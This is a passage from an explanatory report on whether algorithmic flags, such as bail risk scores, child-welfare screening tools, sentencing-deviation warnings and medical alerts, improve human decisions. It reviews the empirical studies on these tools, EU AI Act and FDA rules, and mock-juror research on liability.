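| People with new criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| People with new violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation more often after seeing it, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of signature bonds stayed the same because two changes offset each other. The judge gave fewer signature bonds when the recommendation was cash bail, and required cash bail less often when the recommendation was a signature bond.

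The first column also shows that the judge's decisions, made without seeing the PSA, differed from its recommendation in 284 of 943 hearings. A failsafe that responded to every conflict would have interrupted 30% of these hearings, compared with about 12% of examinations in the Scottish breast-screening study. In 195 hearings it would have recommended cash bail when the judge was about to release someone on a signature bond, and in the other 89 it would have recommended a signature bond when the judge was about to impose cash bail.

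To find out whether the judge made better decisions with the PSA, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. They counted two kinds of error. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court, which the county can observe. The other is cash bail for someone who would have appeared anyway, which it can't. But that second number equals everyone who would have appeared on a signature bond, minus those who received one and did appear. The first of these quantities is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it drops out of the comparison:

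change in error rate = change in (share given a signature bond who missed court − share given a signature bond who appeared)

The two shares were 23.1% and 51.6% of all cases without the PSA and 23.3% and 51.1% with it, so the error rate rose by less than one percentage point. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of the judge's decisions for missed court dates or for new crime.

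They also estimated that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge over missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well. That result depends on treating needless bail as no better or worse than failing to require bail from someone who then misbehaves. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of the hearings and the judge imposed it in a quarter, so anyone who regards a new crime as much worse than needless bail might still prefer the PSA. Imai and colleagues likewise say its recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough.

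The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covered the whole trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. It found that commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But the PSA had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

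Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the PSA may have been a poor guide to risk in Dane County, because people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself may have changed few people's behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even perfect bail decisions would have prevented misconduct by only about that share of people, and the timing of the advice would have made little difference.

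The county planned to print the PSA for every eligible person in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Whether overriding the score improves decisions

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city often departed from the algorithm's recommendation, whether people's scores were low or high. Angelova and colleagues tested whether those overrides made decisions more accurate by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They matched the rates because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if every choice is sensible.

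If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, the comparison was with the 70% who had the lowest risk scores. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released is known, but the rate for the low-score group had to be estimated because the judge detained some of its members. Cases reached judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with low scores, so their cases showed how such defendants tended to behave. The researchers extrapolated from these lenient judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released.

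The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. Without assumptions about the people the judges detained, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. With the extrapolation, the estimate was 90%. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent new crimes.

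The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for people with similar records. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after some other defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

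In Dane County, human decisions beat the tool, but in this city most judges' overrides made things worse. The two studies differed in their tools, courts and questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with a considerably harsher tool, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before comparing. Grimon and Mills (2026) also point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection, that the early Dane County analysis evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

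The city's judges had already seen the score when they overrode it, so a flag repeating it after the decision would have given them no new information. A failsafe that hid the score until after the decision would give the court a record of each judge's unaided decisions. But the court, unlike a hospital, would still find it hard to tell judges how often earlier flags had been right. When a judge detains someone because of a flag, or despite a flag recommending release, nobody finds out whether that person would have behaved well. The court can check only the flags that end in release, and these are not a representative sample of all flags.

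### Warnings about draft rulings

Two systems outside bail hearings come closer to a failsafe, because they examine a decision that someone has already drafted. Some courts in China use software that compares a draft judgment with past ones. It extracts facts such as the offense, the amount stolen and any earlier convictions, finds cases that share them, and calculates the usual range of sentences. If the draft falls too far outside that range, the judge gets a warning. In some courts, the judge's superiors also see the warning and can ask for an explanation. Courts in Jiangsu province were early users. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that encouraged such warnings as a tool of court management but stated that AI output is only a reference for judges.

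The warnings could catch oversights, such as a misread sum or a forgotten rule on repeat offenders. They could also discourage corruption, since a judge who had taken a bribe would have to explain an unusually light sentence. But no published experiment seems to have measured how often judges change a sentence after a warning, or whether the new sentences are better.

A warning of this kind shows only that a ruling departs from past ones, which may themselves be wrong. Suppose judges have usually given three years for a certain kind of theft, and that this is too harsh. A judge who drafts a sentence of 18 months gets a warning, while one who repeats the mistake gets none. If the first judge raises the sentence to three years, it joins the database, the usual range narrows, and the next judge who departs from it is even more likely to get a warning. Agreement among past rulings is good evidence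 that they are right only if the judges reached them independently and had some way of getting them right. After a few years of warnings, the rulings would no longer be independent.

It can also be unclear what the usual ruling is. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A warning system trained on these rulings would treat the habits of whoever had heard the most cases as the norm. More consistent rulings would be fairer in one respect, because a person's liberty would depend less on who was on duty, but they would not show which magistrate had been right.

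The same study suggests what such warnings would pick up. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for decisions that no simple model of that magistrate's habits could explain. These made up between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. When the researchers read the records for a sample of them, every one involved an error in the data or forms, charges in another county that were missing from the data, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but that weren't in the database. A warning about a data error could be useful. In the other cases, the magistrate had information that the software lacked, and so had good reason to keep the decision.

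The US Social Security Administration's Insight software checks the text of disability appeal decisions for signs of error. The agency's administrative law judges hear appeals from people who have been refused benefits, and each decision must follow a long series of legal steps. A draft might, for example, say that a claimant can do only seated work and then name a job that requires standing, or it might cite a regulation that doesn't exist. Staff who write decisions in hearing offices can run Insight before a decision goes out, and staff who handle further appeals can use it to review decisions already issued.

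Most of these flags concern oversights, which the writer can confirm by rereading the draft. They don't depend on an accurate database of past outcomes. But a draft without contradictions can still reach the wrong result, for example because the judge disbelieved a truthful claimant. There seems to be no published randomized trial of Insight either, so its effect on whether the right people receive benefits is unknown. EU law makes special provision for some tools that detect deviations from earlier decisions, so the difference between these two kinds of check also matters legally.

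### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies also face a version of the selective labels problem. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to send someone to investigate, which is called "screening in" the report. If they don't, abuse may continue without the agency learning of it.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at this stage since August 2016. The tool uses records of earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice and public services to produce a score from 1 to 20. In its first version, one model predicted whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years, and another whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score from either model for any child in the family. A placement score of 18 or more brought up the label "mandatory screen-in," although staff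 could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

It is not quite clear whether the call screener makes a judgment before seeing the tool's score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) write that the screener makes a recommendation, then runs the tool and sends the recommendation and score to a supervisor. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) write that the screener uses the score in making the recommendation. The two research teams shared members, so the accounts may differ because practice varied among screeners. In both accounts, the tool is decision support for the supervisor, who makes the final decision.

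A software fault created a natural experiment. For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some families' scores were too low or too high. Most were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

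Staff paid attention to the tool. The county still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose different ones. For families whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that showed the label on screen but only 57% of those that showed it by mistake, so they were not following the scores blindly.

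This is clearer where scores were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good choices, because the county went on to offer services to more than half of the underrated families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Staff could do this because they had the same records as the tool, and the fault had not affected their copy. They had also heard the call, and many had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained with the tool from the start would do as well. They also note that the tool gave no explanation. Showing the inputs might have helped staff notice the zeros, or it might have led them not to check the original records.

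The study has limits. Its recalculated scores are what the tool should have shown, and they could still be wrong about a child. Staff also still investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since staff investigated almost half of all reports, but others may have happened because an override required a supervisor's approval. The study can't separate the effect of that requirement from the effect of the score.

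Staff also reduced the racial disparity in investigations. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9% with staff making the decisions. The algorithm was better at predicting the outcomes its designers had chosen, foster care and further reports. But the workers told the researchers that they were trying to judge other things, including whether the child was safe now. When a tool predicts one thing and a person is judging another, a flag may show only that the two results differ, not that either is wrong.

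### A randomized experiment in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, the county's software randomly showed the score for some families and withheld it for others. The experiment covered 4,681 children. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group, so the researchers could compare having the tool throughout with never having it.

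Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They first heard the details of each call read aloud. Then, if the family was in the right group, one of them looked up each child's score, from 1 to 20, for the chance of entering foster care within two years. The score summarized the family's history with the agency and did not reflect the new allegation. Teams did not have to use the score, but according to their notes they looked at it in at least 73% of cases. They decided together and investigated about 30% of reports.

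Grimon and Mills needed an outcome that didn't depend on the agency's own decisions, so they used statewide hospital records, which existed whether or not anyone had investigated the family. The table shows the average number of visits or admissions per child, starting 30 days after the child entered the experiment.

| Type of hospital visit | Average without the score | Difference with the score | p-value |
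|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six figures fell, but no single drop is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An index of harm combining all six was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the analysis of the worst cases, so these last two results are encouraging but not proof. They detected no change in how often children entered foster care or how often people reported them again.

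The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. With it, the gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but this could be due to chance. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and corrected. They also found that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. Only 170 children in the experiment were recorded as Black, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

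Teams with the score made better choices about which children to investigate. Surprisingly, they did so without investigating more families, and in both groups a child's chance of being investigated hardly depended on the score. Among children who were not investigated, those assessed by teams with the score later suffered less harm, although this difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

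Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, they were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody, and more likely to use words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate." Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together the family's past and left them more attention for what had changed. A family with a long history and a high score might gain little from another visit, while a new partner in the home or a sudden injury might call for one. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. The notes can't show whether the number itself mattered or whether any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well.

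A failsafe would probably have missed most of this benefit. It would have compared the team's decision with the score, and the two were largely unrelated. If teams investigated 30% of the 1,320 children who scored 16 or more, the same rate as for children overall, they would have left roughly 900 without an investigation. Flagging all of those decisions would have produced a flag for about one child in five. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule requiring teams to investigate children with high scores would have produced worse results than teams using both the score and their own judgment. A team that followed only some of the flags might have done better than that rule, but it would have seen the score only after the discussion that the score seems to have improved.

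## Who answers for the decision, and what the rules require

Software in a benefits office could recommend a decision to officials while they consider a claim, or compare their finished decisions with past ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the first use normally makes the software "high-risk," while the second may not. American rules for medical software depend more on whether the clinician can check the reasons for the output than on when it appears. If a decision leads to harm, a court may ask whether the person who made it received a warning and how they responded.

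### When a check escapes the EU's high-risk rules

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be part of a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as making decisions about public benefits, hiring or law enforcement, or helping judges apply the law. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters, and the organizations that use them also have duties.

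Article 6(3) exempts some of the systems listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the rules, gives four grounds for exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The third ground, Article 6(3)(c), comes closest to describing a failsafe. The system must be meant to detect patterns in decisions or departures from earlier patterns, and must not be meant to "replace or influence the previously completed human assessment, without proper human review." A recital in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* explains that the risk is lower because the system is used after a person has finished the assessment.

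The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three limits on this exemption:

1. The person must have completed every necessary step of the assessment.
2. The system may only compare the decision with earlier ones. It must not infer criteria from those decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
3. A person must carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review before the comparison changes or replaces the assessment. The review should cover the system's result and everything the original assessment took into account.

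The Commission adds that the system should provide information about the discrepancy as well as flag it, so that such a review is possible.

The ban on proposing a new assessment may exclude many other failsafes. A model trained on past benefits decisions has inferred criteria from them. If an official can only grant or refuse a claim, flagging a refusal also amounts to recommending a grant. The provider could reply that the software only reports a deviation, and the draft does not make clear when a comparison becomes a proposal. It would be legally safer to use a simpler check, such as showing the official that the office granted 95% of past claims with the same recorded facts.

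### Whether a flag influences the assessment

A failsafe is useful only if its flags sometimes make an official reconsider, and a flag that does so influences the assessment. Whether this rules out the exemption depends on how one reads Article 6(3)(c). On a strict reading, the system must not be meant to influence the assessment at all. On a looser reading, it may influence the assessment if a person properly reviews the case first. The looser reading fits the text better, because the words about human review would otherwise add nothing.

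The Commission also takes the looser reading, accepting that a comparison can inform a review that changes or replaces the original assessment. But it wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly, in light of the general rule that an exempt system does not materially influence the outcome. Its main example is software that analyzes completed eligibility checks for quality assurance and reporting, without proposing outcomes on live cases. A failsafe that interrupts officials before they issue a decision differs considerably from that example, so a provider that relied on the exemption would be taking a legal risk.

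On this reading, the danger is that an official accepts a flag too quickly. An official who accepts one after 30 seconds has in effect let the software replace the original assessment without proper review, whereas dismissing it that quickly leaves the assessment in place.

Software that looks for gaps within a draft can be exempted more easily. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions that the draft seems not to address. It can be exempt as a system that improves completed work, provided it doesn't suggest answers or assess witnesses' credibility. The Insight software's search for contradictions in disability decisions would probably qualify on similar grounds if a European agency used it. Warnings that a criminal sentence departs from the usual range, like those in Chinese courts, would have to meet the stricter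 terms of Article 6(3)(c).

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or likely behavior. A failsafe built on a reoffending risk score would profile people, so if Annex III covers its use, it is high-risk whether the score appears before or after the decision.

A system can also lose the exemption by profiling the decision-maker. The Commission's example is a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Court software that rated individual judges for their superiors could lose the exemption for the same reason.

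The table applies the draft guidelines to several tools.

| Tool | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Recommendation that a benefits official sees while deciding | High-risk |
| Comparison of finished benefits decisions with past ones, with details of each discrepancy | May be exempt under Article 6(3)(c) |
| Check for factual questions that a judge's draft leaves out | May be exempt as an improvement to completed work |
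| Prediction of a person's behavior, used to flag a finished decision | High-risk because of profiling |
| Image model in a medical device that needs outside assessment, in either design | High-risk, with no exemption available |

An official makes the final decision in the first case, but the Commission states that requiring human involvement is not enough to take a tool out of the high-risk category. The last row means that if a breast-screening device needs an outside assessment, Article 6(3) gives a failsafe no legal advantage over decision support.

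Providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt. They must document their reasons before putting the system on the market and register it in an EU database. Authorities can review the classification and penalize providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

These rules are not yet fully in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations but left Article 6(3) unchanged. The rules for Annex III systems apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission published its guidelines as a draft in May 2026, so the final wording may differ.

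### Whether the clinician can check the reasons

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, and may require a review before a company can sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that the agency issued in January, explains the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

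1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as laboratory instruments and heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

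None of the criteria depends on whether the clinician decides first. The nodule model is a device under either design because it analyzes an image. A drug-interaction alert can fall outside device regulation even though it works as a failsafe.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a bare flag to meet, because a message that reads only "Review this order" gives the doctor nothing to check. The FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested it, which they can do in the labeling. But the agency also recommends that the output itself show relevant information about the patient and any missing or unexpected data.

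One of the FDA's examples shows what a better flag could look like. When a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, the software flags that the patient's potassium or magnesium is low. Low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous. Because the flag includes the evidence for the warning, the doctor can look up the laboratory result and judge whether the warning makes sense, without having to trust the software.

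The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, even if the software explains its output, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the explanation. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is therefore a device, and a sepsis alert probably is too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency still hasn't clarified which decisions count as time-critical. This uncertainty matters for failsafes because they flag a decision after it has been made, when less time remains.

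The FDA bases this approach partly on automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure. Its account includes errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A failsafe could cause such errors when it gives no warning, and the clinician would then have no reasons to review. The fourth criterion therefore addresses automation bias only for recommendations that clinicians see.

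### How mock jurors judge a rejected warning

A failsafe can create a record showing that the doctor made a decision, received a warning and kept the decision. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such a record could hurt the doctor in court if the warning was right.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein led with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about patients or their families suing radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the case mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table gives the results for a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed.

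| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Almost 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it more harshly if the AI had been right. Bernstein suggests that people tend to see AI as infallible, and that telling them its error rates corrects this impression. But the reported drop from 50% to 33% is for a radiologist who agreed with the AI, so it doesn't show how much error rates would help one who had rejected a correct flag.

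Jurors are also affected by whether the radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. One group was told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other that the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with the result.

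Among participants whose case involved a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those whose case involved two. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11 to 33. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), which reports the study's publication in *Nature Health*, describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the relative increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

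This favors a failsafe or a two-step workflow over decision support, because both produce a reading made without AI. But the experiment changed two things at once, so jurors may have valued either the independent first reading or the second look. A radiologist who signed a report and dismissed the flag without looking again might get no such protection. The experiment didn't test that case.

Research on treatment decisions shows that jurors also consider what the AI recommended. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Their analysis included 1,202 American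 adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

All participants read about a chemotherapy dose that had harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice 5.45 on average and rejecting it 4.74, while German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable.

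Physicians who rejected standard advice may have been penalized partly for giving an unusual dose, rather than for disagreeing with the AI. Comparing two physicians who both gave a nonstandard dose removes that difference. After the patient came to harm, Americans rated the physician 5.16 if the AI had recommended the dose and 4.74 if it had advised against it. German physicians also gave a significantly higher rating when the AI had recommended the dose, but the German public rated the two physicians about the same.

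None of these experiments reproduces a trial, where both sides can question the tool's reliability. They also concern patients who were harmed, so they can't show how people would judge the many doctors who are right to reject a false alarm.

### Yielding for self-protection

Doctors who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to yield to flags they don't believe. Let r be the number of times worse it is to miss an illness than to call back a healthy person. Yielding to a flag is worthwhile if the chance that it is right is greater than:

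1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless callback, the doctor should yield to flags with more than about a 5% chance of being right. If the fear of being sued over an ignored warning makes a miss seem 100 times as bad, the doctor will yield even to flags with a chance of just over 1%. Flags with a 2% chance lead to 49 needless callbacks for each ill person found. The patients bear most of the burden of those callbacks, while the doctor avoids the risk of a lawsuit.

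*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging in which more than 52% of respondents said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on stored images, where a lawyer might find them years later. Judges facing reelection were more likely to follow recommendations to detain people just before the vote, so they seem to respond to similar pressure.

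But fear of liability doesn't make everyone yield to the tool. Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts, even though the software can record each override. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists and found that about half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey measured trust rather than behavior, so some of these radiologists may still yield to protect themselves. No experiment described here measured how often that happens.

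An analysis in the *BMJ* in 2026 argues that clinicians are being made responsible for the safety of AI. The objection is particularly strong when the tool gives only a bare flag. The hospital chose the tool and its threshold, and the developer knows how it performed in testing. The doctor may not know the threshold or the test performance, yet will be on record as the last person who could have prevented the harm.

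### The case for keeping a record

A patient whose doctor ignored a correct warning has a strong interest in finding out. Deleting the record of the warning would protect careless doctors along with careful ones, and keep the hospital from learning which flags doctors wrongly reject.

An infant died after a visit to a Penda Health clinic in Kenya, and because the record is incomplete, nobody knows whether the clinician saw a red alert. A reliable log would have shown whether to look for the cause in the software or in the clinician's response.

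A record can protect doctors as well. A failsafe can store the provisional decision, the flag, the time the doctor spent on the second look and the reason for any override. A note such as "unchanged since 2021" shows that the doctor considered the warning and had evidence against it. If the hospital also keeps the tool's error rates, a court can see how often similar flags were false alarms. It may then decide that the hospital or the developer is responsible for a poor threshold.

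The record therefore improves accountability only if it covers the tool and the institution as well as the doctor. Rules that require doctors to write a long justification when they override the tool, but nothing when they defer to it, would strengthen the incentive to defer. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases and by reviewing needless callbacks as well as missed illnesses.

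### Rules that rely on human review

The European exemption and the American exclusion both assume that a person can review the software's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who uses it.

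Green wrote mainly about people who check algorithms. A failsafe reverses those roles, but once it raises a flag, the person has to evaluate the algorithm's output, so Green's criticism applies again. Evidence from courts and child protection partly supports that criticism. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, but staff in Allegheny County, who had information the tool lacked, noticed many incorrect scores.

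Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to present evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight, and submit their case to public review. This would be slower and more expensive than adding a human reviewer, and a small agency might not have enough cases for a convincing test. But it would put the burden of proof on the organizations that choose the tool.

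The EU exemption requires much less. As the Commission describes it, the provider's assessment must cover the system's purpose, why Annex III applies, which ground for exemption the system meets and why it doesn't profile people. The list doesn't include evidence that reviewers can tell correct flags from false alarms. A provider could supply that evidence by testing the system with reviewers on cases with known answers, then reporting what share of the correct flags and what share of the false alarms they accepted.
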